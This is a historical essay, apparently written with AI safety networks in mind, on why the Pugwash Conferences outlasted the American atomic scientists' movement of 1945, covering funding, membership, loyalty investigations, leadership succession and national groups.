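# Pugwash and the Staying Power of Scientist Networks on Nuclear Risk

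## What were the scientist networks on nuclear risk, and what counts as lasting?

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private international meetings at which scientists and other specialists discuss how to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Both the meetings and the organisation that runs them are usually called "Pugwash", after the village in Nova Scotia, Canada, where 22 scientists from ten countries met in July 1957. Pugwash still holds conferences. In 1995 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born British physicist who ran it for its first sixteen years.

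Scientists and doctors built several other networks against nuclear war after 1945. Some faded within five years, while others lasted for decades. Researchers who worry about severe risks from advanced AI are now building their own networks, so it is useful to understand why some groups last.

### From the atomic bomb to Bravo

The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, a committee of project scientists in Chicago under the physicist James Franck sent the Secretary of War a report. In it they asked the government not to use the bomb on civilians and to seek international control of nuclear energy. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, called this the first collective opinion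 that scientists had given on the political and ethical consequences of their discovery. The United States still dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. In his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) told Americans that other countries had always been likely to develop the bomb. He reminded them that scientists had agreed almost unanimously in 1945 that the underlying theory was already widely known. American intelligence analysts had not expected the test so soon, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. They did not yet know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project.

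The hydrogen bomb came next. It uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than a fission bomb. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested one, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) puts the yield at 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb; planners had expected 6. Because the device stood on a coral reef, the explosion threw up huge quantities of radioactive debris, which came down as fallout. The fallout sickened people on nearby atolls, and American authorities evacuated more than 200 islanders. It also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* (Lucky Dragon), which was 14 miles outside the zone the US Navy had closed. One of the crew died that September.

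Rotblat worked out from the fallout on the boat that the bomb had a third stage, a second round of fission after the fusion, and that this made it so dirty. The public needed to know this, and American officials had tried to conceal it. That a physicist outside the American weapons programme found it out strongly supported the view that scientists had a particular job to do on nuclear risk.

### Why scientists, and why some refused

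According to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, the view that special competence brought special responsibility dates from the months after Hiroshima. Concern about fallout renewed it. The British philosopher and veteran anti-war campaigner Bertrand Russell warned of the hydrogen bomb in a BBC radio talk on 23 December 1954 that reached perhaps seven million people. The German physicist Max Born wrote to him the next month. Born had never worked on nuclear physics but felt responsible for what physicists had done collectively, and he suggested a statement by Nobel laureates.

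Russell also liked the idea because he thought scientific training taught detachment, so scientists from hostile blocs might agree on the facts where their governments could not. He drafted a statement, secured Albert Einstein's support and began asking other eminent scientists to sign.

Many of the scientists Russell approached declined to sign. Nickerson (2013), in *Taking a Stand*, examined the replies in Russell's archive and found scientists divided over their public role. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked what new information such a declaration could contain, since the dangers were already well known. Homi Bhabha, who was collecting data in India on the effects of nuclear weapons, feared that signing would prejudice the work. Wolfgang Pauli doubted that physicists could agree among themselves, let alone influence governments. Several others refused to sign alongside Communists,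 and the Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn warned that the Soviet side had previously misused peace resolutions as propaganda.

Bohr had a point, but Russell assumed that most people still pictured ruined cities and did not understand what fallout could do far beyond them. He also expected the mix of signatories to matter as much as the text, because a warning from people on both sides of the Cold War would be harder to dismiss as one side's propaganda.

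### The Manifesto and the meeting

Russell read out the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), now the founding text of Pugwash, at a London press conference on 9 July 1955. Eleven people had signed it, nine of them Nobel laureates. Russell received Einstein's signature just after learning that Einstein had died. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and they invited scientists to "assemble in conference" to appraise the danger. The invitation, which led to the Pugwash conferences, was nearly left out. Russell had not been keen on a conference, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, insisted on including it.

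Arranging the meeting took two more years. The organisers sent invitations for New Delhi in December 1956, but Russell cancelled after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. They then took up an earlier offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, to pay for the meeting if they held it in Pugwash, his birthplace. They sent 64 letters. Thirty scientists accepted and 22 came: seven from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Fourteen were physicists. Russell was too ill to travel and sent a recorded message.

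Accounts differ on how many Soviet scientists attended, but three is the better figure. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count four among the 22 scientists. Four Soviets did fly in from Moscow, but one of them, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as interpreter and staff. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born American biophysicist who was also translating, caught him adding a propaganda slant to a colleague's remarks.

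They met in a hall that served as the village schoolroom, with the press shut out, and split into committees on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibility of scientists. The first committee judged that the hazard from the tests so far was small compared with natural hazards, but that a general nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions outright and as many again through fallout. The participants thought such a war would most likely start with a war between two smaller countries in which America and Russia intervened on opposite sides.

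Twenty people signed Thinkers Lodge's *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada, July 1957* (1957). The Canadian physicist John Foster did not sign, and neither did Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had petitioned against using the bomb in 1945. Szilard abstained after helping to prepare the statement, according to a letter by the hostess, *Anne Eaton on 1957 conference* (1957).

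Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. He attributed its success largely to scientific habits of mind and to physicists' trust in each other's work. That may be right, but the guests were also self-selected, since some of those who suspected a political motive had declined the invitation. The participants agreed to keep meeting and left the arrangements to a small Continuing Committee.

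In their statement, the signatories also acknowledged that scientists could speak with special competence only about scientific and technical matters, but that discussing these would be fruitful only if it took politics into account. Russell had gone further in 1955, telling the American geneticist Hermann Muller that how to avoid war was a political matter outside scientists' expertise. These scientists got a hearing because of their work in physics, but by Rotblat's own account, politics came to occupy most of Pugwash's time.

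### Disarmament, arms control and Track II diplomacy

Disarmament means getting rid of weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, or on their testing or use, that leave the rival arsenals in place. A treaty that caps each side's missiles is arms control, but it may also be a step towards scrapping them, so the line between the two can blur.

Russell and his co-signatories wanted to end war itself and regarded an agreement to ban nuclear weapons as a useful first step. They thought a ban alone would not be enough. If war came, they argued, both sides would start building hydrogen bombs again, because a side that held back would lose. The scientists at Pugwash repeated the aim of ending war two years later, but added that trust between nations tends to grow from small beginnings and that even narrow agreements could matter a great deal. For the next thirty years, Pugwash worked mainly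 toward narrow agreements of this kind. Rotblat described the treaties of the period as brakes on the arms race, and wrote that Pugwash resumed its push for the total elimination of nuclear weapons only after the Berlin Wall fell.

Track II diplomacy is unofficial talk between people who do not represent their governments but can reach them (Track I is the official kind). When an official negotiator suggests an idea, it counts as an offer, but a physicist can suggest the same idea at a private meeting without committing anyone. The others can criticize it, and everyone can then tell a minister or an adviser at home what the other side seemed willing to consider. British Pugwash (2025), the movement's national group in Britain, describes its method as one in which people attend as individuals, mostly off the record, and pass information to the highest levels of government.

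It is somewhat doubtful that the Soviet participants attended "as individuals", since Anne Eaton noted in 1957 that the Soviet Academy of Sciences had chosen them. This was partly useful for Track II diplomacy, because people the Academy trusted were more likely to be listened to by someone in power in Moscow.

### The other networks, and some dates

The atomic scientists' movement was the American campaign for international control of nuclear energy that began in 1945 and produced the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Doty group was a US-Soviet study group on arms control, led on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. It grew out of Pugwash and ended in 1975. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) is a federation of national doctors' organisations founded in 1980. The university arms control centres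 are research and training institutes that developed with money from private foundations. The AI safety network is by far the youngest, and consists of the researchers, institutes, training programmes, funders and recurring meetings concerned with severe risks from advanced AI.

The nuclear networks all worked to a calendar that other people set:

- 1961: Berlin crisis. East Germany builds the Berlin Wall, and American and Soviet tanks face each other across the border.
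- 1962: Cuban missile crisis. The United States discovers Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two powers come close to war.
- 1963: Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agree to stop nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them, and those with them undertake to negotiate towards disarmament.
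- 1972: Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The two superpowers limit their defences against missiles, since a shield on one side invites more missiles on the other.
- Early 1980s: renewed tension. Both sides deploy new missiles in Europe, arms talks break down and huge crowds protest.
- 1987: Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The superpowers agree to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. This one is disarmament, for a single class of weapon.
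- 1991: the Soviet Union collapses.

Pugwash has claimed a share in several of these treaties, which is easier to assert than to prove.

### Four measures of staying power

Salience is how much attention the public, the press and politicians give a danger at a given time. Bravo raised the salience of nuclear war, and the crises of 1961 and 1962 raised it again. Salience also falls, often long before the danger does. A network's staying power is its ability to keep meeting, recruiting, raising money and being heard by governments for decades, including when salience is low.

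That definition contains four tests. The first is whether a network still meets, which is the easiest to check because meetings leave dates and lists of names. The second is whether new people, especially younger ones, replace the founders. The third is whether money keeps coming after the first donor leaves or dies. The fourth is whether the network reaches governments, meaning that officials listen, even if they don't change what they do. This is the hardest to establish. Kraft and colleagues point out that Pugwash's influence is difficult to assess because its work is informal, and that many of the relevant records remain classified.

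A body can pass one of these tests and fail another, as Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association did. British scientists founded it in March 1946 as a smaller counterpart to the American federation, and it began with a memorandum on international control. Then the British government decided to build its own bomb. The association's vice-presidents included men close to the establishment, and by Rotblat's account they virtually vetoed anti-nuclear statements. After that, the association had no real influence on policy, despite its establishment connections. It lasted until 1959.

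Rotblat was the association's executive vice-president, so he was hardly a neutral witness. Still, judged as of 1955, the association passes the first test, at least in that it was still operating with officers and a name, and clearly fails the fourth. Its ineffective years had one use, which was that Rotblat, as one of its officers, met Rabinowitch, who was acting for the American federation, to plan a conference with Soviet scientists. By 1955 the two had an agenda, which the 22 scientists used at Pugwash.

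## Why did the atomic scientists' movement of 1945 fade within five years?

The American federation that Rabinowitch represented in his talks with Rotblat had once been much more prominent. In 1945 and 1946 its members helped defeat one bill in Congress and pass another, and gave lectures and radio talks across the country. By 1951 the federation had one paid employee and was asking members to find $300 so it could keep its office open past the summer.

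### From the laboratories to Congress

Manhattan Project scientists first organised where they worked. Those in Chicago formed the Atomic Scientists of Chicago in September 1945 and began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the atomic scientists of Chicago records 1943-1955* (2007). Colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos set up their own associations. They all kept quiet for about two months at the War Department's request.

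On 3 October 1945 the War Department released the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military control of atomic energy in peacetime and kept the wartime secrecy rules. By the end of the month, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004), an undergraduate thesis that relies on the histories by Alice Kimball Smith and Jessica Wang, describes the members as mostly young, rank-and-file researchers. Of the 23 delegates at the Washington office that November, only six were 35 or older. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, senior figures in the project who now advised the government, stayed out of the movement and endorsed the bill.

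The scientists had effectively stopped the bill by December. Senator Brian McMahon, an ally, then introduced a bill to put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Congress tightened the new bill's security provisions after Canada announced that several scientists had been involved in espionage, but the bill became law in August 1946.

The scientists were well placed to win this fight. It was over how Americans should run American laboratories, which the scientists understood better than most congressmen, and any voter they persuaded could write to a congressman.

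### The aim they could not reach

Above all, the scientists wanted international control of atomic energy. They supported an American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which proposed an international authority to develop atomic energy for peaceful use. Existing bombs would be eliminated once nations had agreed on a system of control. Rotblat considered the report an important outcome of the scientists' own debates. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a version of it that became known as the Baruch Plan.

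Under the plan, an international body would own the atomic plants, and no great power could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters. The Soviet Union would not accept either condition, and its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, insisted on a separate convention to abolish atomic bombs. Early in 1948 the Federation's executive secretary noted in its *Newsletter* (1948) that each side seemed to believe the other would never submit to inspection. That spring the negotiators declared a deadlock.

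Meanwhile the scientists had been trying to win over the American public. The Federation's 1946 paperback of essays, *One World or None*, sold more than 100,000 copies, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. In May 1946 Einstein became chairman of a new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for the movement. That November it set out to raise $1 million, about $10 million in today's money, and it later paid for leaflets, lectures and some of the first documentary films about nuclear weapons (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021). In a fundraising letter, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947) told Americans that "there is no secret and there is no defense", and that control could come only if the peoples of the world understood this and insisted on it.

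This approach looks weak in hindsight because an alarmed American public could frighten Congress but had no influence over the Soviet government. It's not obvious what the scientists should have done instead, since Soviet and Western scientists had almost no contact while Stalin was alive.

### Money, members and staff

The Emergency Committee's first appeal raised nearly $100,000, but the committee could not support the Federation because paying for lobbying would have ended its tax exemption. The Federation's member associations refused to seek tax-exempt status themselves, because they would have had to stop lobbying and present both sides in all their educational work. In December 1946 the Federation set up a separate educational association, which could take the committee's money and started with $13,600. The movement now had a lobby, two educational bodies and a fundraising committee,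 and in 1948 the executive secretary complained that outsiders found so many organisations confusing.

The Federation's own figures run as follows:

- 1946: It spent $23,368 between January and August and was $10,000 in debt by September, Drueding reports. Last-minute donations from members kept it going.
- 1948: It had nearly 2,500 members, according to *Our History*, its own account. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, counts 20 local associations. Two people ran the Washington office. From the middle of the year the Federation lived almost entirely on dues.
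- 1949: Some chapters had suspended their activities by October, when the *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1949) announced the first large membership drive. The November issue (1949) put the result so far at just over 100 new or renewed members.
- 1950: The January issue (1950) listed ten chapters.
- 1951: The budget was $7,300, which the Federation raised "only with difficulty", according to the May issue (1951). It paid one secretary, and volunteers did everything else.
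- 1952: Members who belonged to no chapter made up 57% of the total, the January issue (1952) reported. Finances had improved, but the Federation was attracting too few graduate students and younger scientists.

At the 1946 rate, the Federation would have spent about $35,000 in a full year, so the 1951 budget was roughly a fifth of that. Membership probably fell by less. Most members paid $5 a year and those on low incomes paid $3, so dues of $7,300 would imply about 1,500 to 2,400 members, if nearly all the money came from dues, as the Federation said. The Federation was short of money mainly because it had lost every other source of income.

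The other bodies closed. The Emergency Committee stopped raising money in June 1948 and legally dissolved in September 1951. The educational association set up in 1946 disbanded once the committee's money ran out, and an older education body, the National Committee for Atomic Information, lost the funding it relied on.

### Did the movement run out of things to ask for?

The simplest explanation for the decline is that by about 1947 the scientists had won the argument about domestic control and were losing the one about international control. The timing fits, since Drueding dates the decline from the autumn of 1946, just after the civilian-control law passed, and the Emergency Committee stopped fundraising within months of the deadlock at the United Nations.

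The committee's internal papers also support this explanation. In May 1948 its fundraiser, Harold Oram, wrote that at least 15,000 Americans still gave it money, but that its members could no longer agree on what to tell them. Some people in the movement now thought only a world government would be enough. Others wanted to be patient with the United Nations, and the chemist Harold Urey, the committee's vice-chairman, was considering an alliance of nations against totalitarianism. The committee came closest to a common position in April 1948, with a statement in favour of more education and continued faith in the United Nations, but only eight of its twelve members signed it. Oram thought that fundraising depended on having a point of view, and the committee stopped while it still had willing donors.

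The Federation had the same trouble a little later. In November 1949 its council concluded that the two powers were no closer to agreement than two and a half years earlier. It also saw that the United States had promised to defend Western Europe by staying ahead in atomic weapons, and that this conflicted with trying to limit them. In December the leadership set aside the Acheson-Lilienthal plan and asked for a group of eminent citizens to devise a new policy. Nobody had devised one by May 1951, when the Federation's new chairman, Lyle Borst, told members there was no published plan for limiting atomic arms. "We have lost our divine inspiration as atomic scientists," he wrote.

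### Loyalty investigations

Membership could also damage a career. In the summer of 1946 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for Communist influence, investigated the scientists at Oak Ridge, and one congressman cited their support for international civilian control as evidence of subversion. The Federation's chairman, William Higinbotham, began policing his own organisation. According to an informer's report that Wang found in FBI files, someone from the Federation told the Attorney General on 26 July that he feared Communists were trying to take over the group. Wang thinks Higinbotham was one of two people who met the Attorney General. Two days later the National Committee for Atomic Information dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher, and 13 of its 14 staff resigned, so the movement lost most of its education staff a few days before it won civilian control.

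Government pressure then increased. Truman introduced loyalty tests for federal employees in March 1947. A year later the House committee, relying on innuendo, called Edward Condon, the physicist who headed the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Less famous scientists had fewer defenders. John and Hildred Blewett, a married couple who were both physicists, waited seven months to start work at the Brookhaven laboratory before officials denied them clearance. J. W. Mauchly lost his clearance in January 1950 because someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, which had become law more than three years earlier.

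Historians weigh the causes differently. Smith, whose history of the movement stops in 1947, thought that scientists drifted back to their laboratories because the United Nations was deadlocked and the Cold War turned out to be tolerable. Wang's work on the FBI files suggests that this account understates the political pressure on scientists. The Federation later obtained the files from her, and in *The Early FAS and the FBI* it describes informants' reports on its meetings and a Navy scientist whose superiors sent him, apparently against his will, to join the San Francisco chapter. The FBI concluded that the Federation was not under Communist control, but members could not have known that at the time. A scientist deciding whether to sign a petition would have had Condon's case in mind.

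Still, the investigations were probably not the main cause. The Federation was in debt six months before the loyalty programme began. The attack on Condon frightened people but also rallied them. A dinner in his honour in April 1948 was a great success and brought the *Bulletin* many donations. Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association also went quiet, and Rotblat blamed its well-connected vice-presidents, without mentioning any investigations. The investigations seem more likely to have made recovery much harder after 1948. In October 1951, the council discussed the Federation's low membership and noted that some scientists had become wary of joining any organisation (*F. A. S. Newsletter*, November 1951).

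### Military money and government advisers

The pressure on scientists came partly through their funding. Clifford Grobstein, writing in the Federation's newsletter in January 1950, said that the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission now dominated American science. They had begun funding university research as a stopgap until Congress created a civilian science foundation, which it still had not done four years later. From 1949 Congress also required FBI investigations of students on the commission's fellowships, even those doing no secret work. This doesn't prove that people left the Federation to protect their grants, but physicists who needed clearance, or whose students did, now had a reason to avoid controversy, as few physicists had before the war.

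Some scientists also found a better way to be heard, as government advisers. Smith pointed out that the government was taking on scientists as advisers so quickly that they could largely "call the tune" themselves. In April 1951 Truman appointed eleven to a new Science Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, both of whom had endorsed the May-Johnson bill. Officials who wanted a physicist's opinion therefore had less need to ask the Federation. But this can't explain why the rank and file left, because they were not getting these appointments.

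### Fear as a message

Oppenheimer wrote to Higinbotham in May 1947 that the Federation would be useful only if scientists stopped acting as "prophets of doom coming out of the desert". He wanted them to be specialised advisers. Oppenheimer had always preferred that role, so he was not a neutral critic. But there is some evidence that the scientists' warnings had lost their force.

The Soviet bomb provides the best test of whether fear alone brought people into the movement. Truman announced it in September 1949, confirming what the scientists had said since 1945, that the American monopoly would not last. If fear were enough, the Federation should have grown quickly that autumn. It launched a membership drive within weeks but gained only about 100 new or renewed members by the end of November. The newsletter's writers found the public's resignation frightening. The council later remarked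 that many issues of 1951 were important, but none had captured scientists' imagination as those of 1945 and 1946 had.

Judging by the Emergency Committee's experience, I think appeals to fear stopped working once the scientists no longer had a remedy to offer. I find this more convincing than the other possible explanation, that people had got used to the danger.

### An office run by volunteers

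In February 1948 the executive secretary opened the newsletter by asking members whether the Federation was needed at all: "Is the struggle worth the effort?" The same issue reported that the Washington office spent 80 hours in a typical month collecting information and 20 to 40 hours on miscellaneous work, which included looking for contributions. The office was constantly losing opportunities, especially in education, because two people could not keep up. The executive secretary argued that the movement had to choose between staying independent on its own small resources and becoming an educational body that could take large donations.

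The Federation in effect chose independence, and came to depend on a few tired people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one volunteer, Alan Shapley, wrote, edited and mailed the newsletter for much of the nearly three years before he retired in June 1951. That August, the Federation's Princeton committee on loyalty problems became inactive because key members had moved to other jobs. In October, the council admitted that the active core was too small and that holding the organisation together demanded disproportionate sacrifices.

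Paid staff would have helped with all of this but probably not have saved the movement of 1945. The Emergency Committee had a professional fundraiser and thousands of donors, and it stopped anyway because its members disagreed. The shortage of staff better explains why the Federation stayed small for so long afterwards.

### What lasted

In 1969 the Federation's budget was still only about $7,000, slightly less than in 1951, and it relied mostly on volunteers. It later recovered, relying increasingly on professional analysts from the mid-1980s, and by 2004 it had a budget of $3 million, about two-thirds of it from private foundations and the rest from government grants, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Federation of American Scientists*. The Federation had kept its name and broad purpose, but members' dues, once its main source of income, came to $125,000, or about 4% of the budget.

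The *Bulletin* was more stable. Rabinowitch edited it from 1945 until he died in 1973 and wrote more than 100 of its leading articles. According to Surf Wiki's *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*, when the committee went dormant, it asked its supporters to give to the *Bulletin* instead, and its remaining assets also went to the magazine. The magazine had an advantage over the committee because its contributors could disagree in print about world government and still produce the next issue.

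Many of the people in the movement also carried on. The Emergency Committee's letter of January 1947 lists eight trustees. Two of them, Einstein and Linus Pauling, signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and two more, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, went to the first meeting at Pugwash.

Rabinowitch and Rotblat concluded from the failure at the United Nations that scientists would have to talk to their counterparts on the other side. That became possible only after Stalin died in March 1953, so the founders of Pugwash had an opportunity that the scientists of 1945 did not. The Federation had recruited members and appealed to the public, whereas Pugwash invited a small number of senior scientists to private meetings and relied on them to speak to their governments. After the first meeting, Rabinowitch and Rotblat sent American and British scientists a questionnaire about what to do next, and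 only a few of those who replied wanted large meetings that would address resolutions to the world.

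## Who ran Pugwash, and how?

The Continuing Committee, which first met in London in December 1957, ran Pugwash. Its five original members were Russell, Rotblat, Rabinowitch, the British physicist Cecil Powell and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. The committee met two or three times a year to decide the place, programme and guest list of each conference. Between meetings, its members wrote, telephoned, and talked privately at scientific meetings and on trains. Kraft and Sachse describe the committee as an inner circle at the top of a hierarchy, although its members liked to stress how informal Pugwash was.

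### From five members to a Council

The committee grew, and scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gradually lost their hold on it:

| Year | Members | Who held the seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 5 | Britain 3, United States 1, Soviet Union 1 |
| 1958 | 9 | 3 each for the same three countries |
| 1962 | 9 | 2 each for the same three; 1 each for Eastern Europe, Western Europe, and India or Japan |
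| 1971 | 17 | United States 3, Soviet Union 3, developing countries 3; the rest for Eastern and Western Europe |
| 1977 (proposed) | 21, plus up to 2 co-opted | United States 3, Soviet Union 3, Britain 2; 7 for the rest of Europe with Canada, Australia, Israel and New Zealand; 6 for Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America |

After the two conferences of 1962, the West German group complained that the Americans, Soviets and British dominated discussions, leaving scientists from smaller countries with little part in them. By then Europeans had formed the European Pugwash Group, which Kraft (2020) describes in *Confronting the German Problem*. From 1959 to 1964, ten to fifteen European scientists met in Geneva, at first about twice a year, to exchange views on the conferences.

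Sharing out the seats probably helped Pugwash survive, because scientists left on the margins had little reason to raise money or organise meetings for it. But it also made the organisation harder to direct. The conferences of 1963 and 1964 produced sharper criticism of the Western alliance, which caused tension inside Pugwash and renewed hostility to it in the United States.

Kraft and Sachse write that the Continuing Committee had twelve members by 1967 and became the Executive Committee that year. They are probably wrong about the change of name, since Pugwash's president was still describing a Continuing Committee in 1971. According to papers that Pugwash (1977) prepared for its Munich conference, the Continuing Committee had by then become the Council, which made policy and normally met once a year. A smaller Executive Committee of at most nine people, drawn mainly from the Council,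 carried out the Council's decisions between sessions. By the early 2000s the Council had 28 members and the Executive Committee six, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Pugwash Conferences*.

### The five-yearly conference

The leaders answered to a larger conference every five years. The first was in London in September 1962, a few weeks after an ordinary small one in Cambridge. The physicist Freeman Dyson reported on both in *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962). He wrote that everyone who had attended both thought the small one more pleasant and much more useful, but he thought the large one had a legitimate purpose. The committee reported on its first five years, and the conference elected a new committee from a wider group of countries and told it to organise only small specialised meetings until the next review.

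Further reviews followed at Ronneby in Sweden in 1967, Oxford in 1972 and Munich in 1977. About 200 people from more than 40 countries came to Ronneby, where they again voted for smaller meetings on narrower topics. Feld (1967) said in his *Annual Report* to American participants that those at Ronneby took up the idea enthusiastically.

It is doubtful how much control such a gathering had. Martin Kaplan, who became chief executive in 1976, admitted that earlier five-yearly conferences had not had enough time to discuss the future of Pugwash properly. Kaplan (1976), *Report of the Director-General*, described a longer process for Munich. The Executive Committee sent Council members a questionnaire and printed it in the newsletter, and the leaders would then draft proposals for the conference to amend or adopt. This gave participants more of a say, but the leaders still wrote the questions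 and drafted the proposals.

Even so, the review was useful in practice because it set a date by which someone had to defend the existing arrangements, find new committee members and ask what Pugwash was for. The American federation of the late 1940s had asked such questions mainly when it was short of money.

The Council now elects its own members and officers, under bylaws adopted in September 2025 (Pugwash, 2025). A nominating committee of up to three people must first consult the national groups, but the groups do not vote. This makes elections cheaper and quicker, though a body that elects its own members can easily keep choosing people like those it already has.

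### The secretary-general

Rotblat became the first secretary-general in 1959 and largely defined the job himself. The post soon carried executive powers and the only permanent seat on the Continuing Committee. He was the only person who attended every meeting of both the committee and the European Pugwash Group, so each learned what the other was doing mainly through him. In 1963 he was editing the newsletter from his home in north-west London, and that year's conference proceedings had to wait until the office could find secretarial help.

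Hannes Alfvén, the Swedish physicist who was then president of Pugwash, said in a 1971 lecture that Rotblat had given most of his free time to building up the movement and keeping it together. Relying so much on one person was a weakness, at least in principle. Pugwash was lucky that Rotblat kept going, because the Federation of American Scientists had also come to depend on a few volunteers, and they wore out.

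Rotblat handed over in 1973 to Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Kaplan followed in 1976. Both successors had long been involved in Pugwash. Feld had chaired the American group since at least 1963. Kaplan, a microbiologist, had first attended in 1958 and had helped pay for the European Pugwash Group, which held some of its meetings at his house. Rotblat also stayed involved. He and Feld both sat in on the Executive Committee in December 1976, according to the newsletter that Pugwash (1977) issued the next month, and the Munich papers included a proposal to invite all former secretaries-general to serve on the Council.

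So the first succession was gradual and took place among people who had worked together for over a decade. Pugwash could still draw on Rotblat's contacts and memory, which mattered because it wrote so little down. But the founder's continued presence may have made it awkward for a successor to change much.

The presidency was a separate, mostly ceremonial post. When the British physicist John Cockcroft died in 1967, immediately after becoming president, Feld called his death a great blow, but Rotblat was still running the office.

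Paolo Cotta-Ramusino served as secretary-general for 22 years, longer than Rotblat, before the Council elected the Argentine physicist Karen Hallberg to succeed him from January 2025. She had been on the Council since 2002, according to Pugwash's *Announcing Karen Hallberg as the next Secretary General* (2024). Under the 2025 bylaws, officers and Council members serve four-year terms, with no more than two in a row unless two-thirds of the whole Council agree to an exception. Former officers may attend Council meetings but not vote. The term limits mean Pugwash will have to find a new secretary-general more often than in the past, which should reduce its dependence on any one person, provided there are enough candidates.

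### The national groups

At the 1958 conference in Austria, the Continuing Committee asked scientists to set up sponsoring bodies in their own countries. There were ten of these national groups by 1962, 22 by 1967 and about 30 by the early 1970s. The Encyclopedia.com entry puts the number at more than fifty in the early 2000s. Pugwash's charter of April 2026 refers to groups active in more than thirty countries and regions (Pugwash, 2026). The last two figures may not be comparable, but they don't suggest recent growth.

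National groups ranged from a few people to several hundred. They proposed participants, paid for their travel where they could, and hosted conferences and smaller meetings. They also kept work going between meetings, which is why many countries set them up, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *British Pugwash Group*.

Most groups relied heavily on one or two senior scientists and could have collapsed without them. The West German group's key early figures, the physicists Werner Kliefoth and Gerd Burkhardt, both died in 1969, but West Germany still hosted the twentieth-anniversary conference in 1977. Elsewhere, ties to institutions that would outlast any individual helped groups survive. The American group was a committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and the academies of Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia sponsored conferences in their countries.

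The groups could run their own affairs only as long as they acted in ways "consistent with the chief criteria of Pugwash", and they had to send the Continuing Committee an annual report and an agreed sum of money. The Munich papers promised them full autonomy, but only over how they organised themselves. The Council decided what they owed and approved the topics of international meetings. Only the Council, or a body it chose, could issue public statements for Pugwash.

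The leaders had few ways to enforce any of this, because they needed the groups at least as much as the groups needed them. In 1963 the committee recommended that the American and Soviet groups each pay the central office $8,000 a year. Four years later Feld put the American contribution at around $5,000.

Governments often had more control over a group than the Continuing Committee did. Communist states chose their own participants, briefed them before conferences and debriefed them afterwards. In the West, participants were freer to criticise their governments, and the leaders tried to invite people from both left and right, including some with ties to the establishment. This loose structure probably helped Pugwash survive, because a Czech committee and an American one could work under very different political conditions and still send people to the same meeting. That would have been much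 harder if both had been branches of one organisation with one set of rules.

### From the invitation to the closing statement

The eleventh conference met in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, in September 1963, just after the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It is a good example of how a meeting ran, and Pugwash's newsletter that October describes it in detail (Pugwash, 1963).

**Invitations.** The Continuing Committee decided whom to invite, often on the recommendation of someone already involved, and nobody could apply. By 1963 most names came from the national groups, and the committee allocated places by country. For the next conference, at Udaipur in India, it planned to invite nine Americans, nine Soviets, six Indians and five Britons, three each from China and France, two each from Ceylon, Japan and Pakistan, and one each from 22 other countries. Allocating places by country kept the meetings balanced,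 but it didn't necessarily bring the best experts. The Munich papers recommended choosing participants for the smaller specialist symposia by expertise instead of geography.

**Preparation.** A Yugoslav committee under the physicist Ivan Supek made the local arrangements for the meeting. Authors were supposed to send in their papers early enough for everyone to read them beforehand. The Continuing Committee met on each of the three days before the opening.

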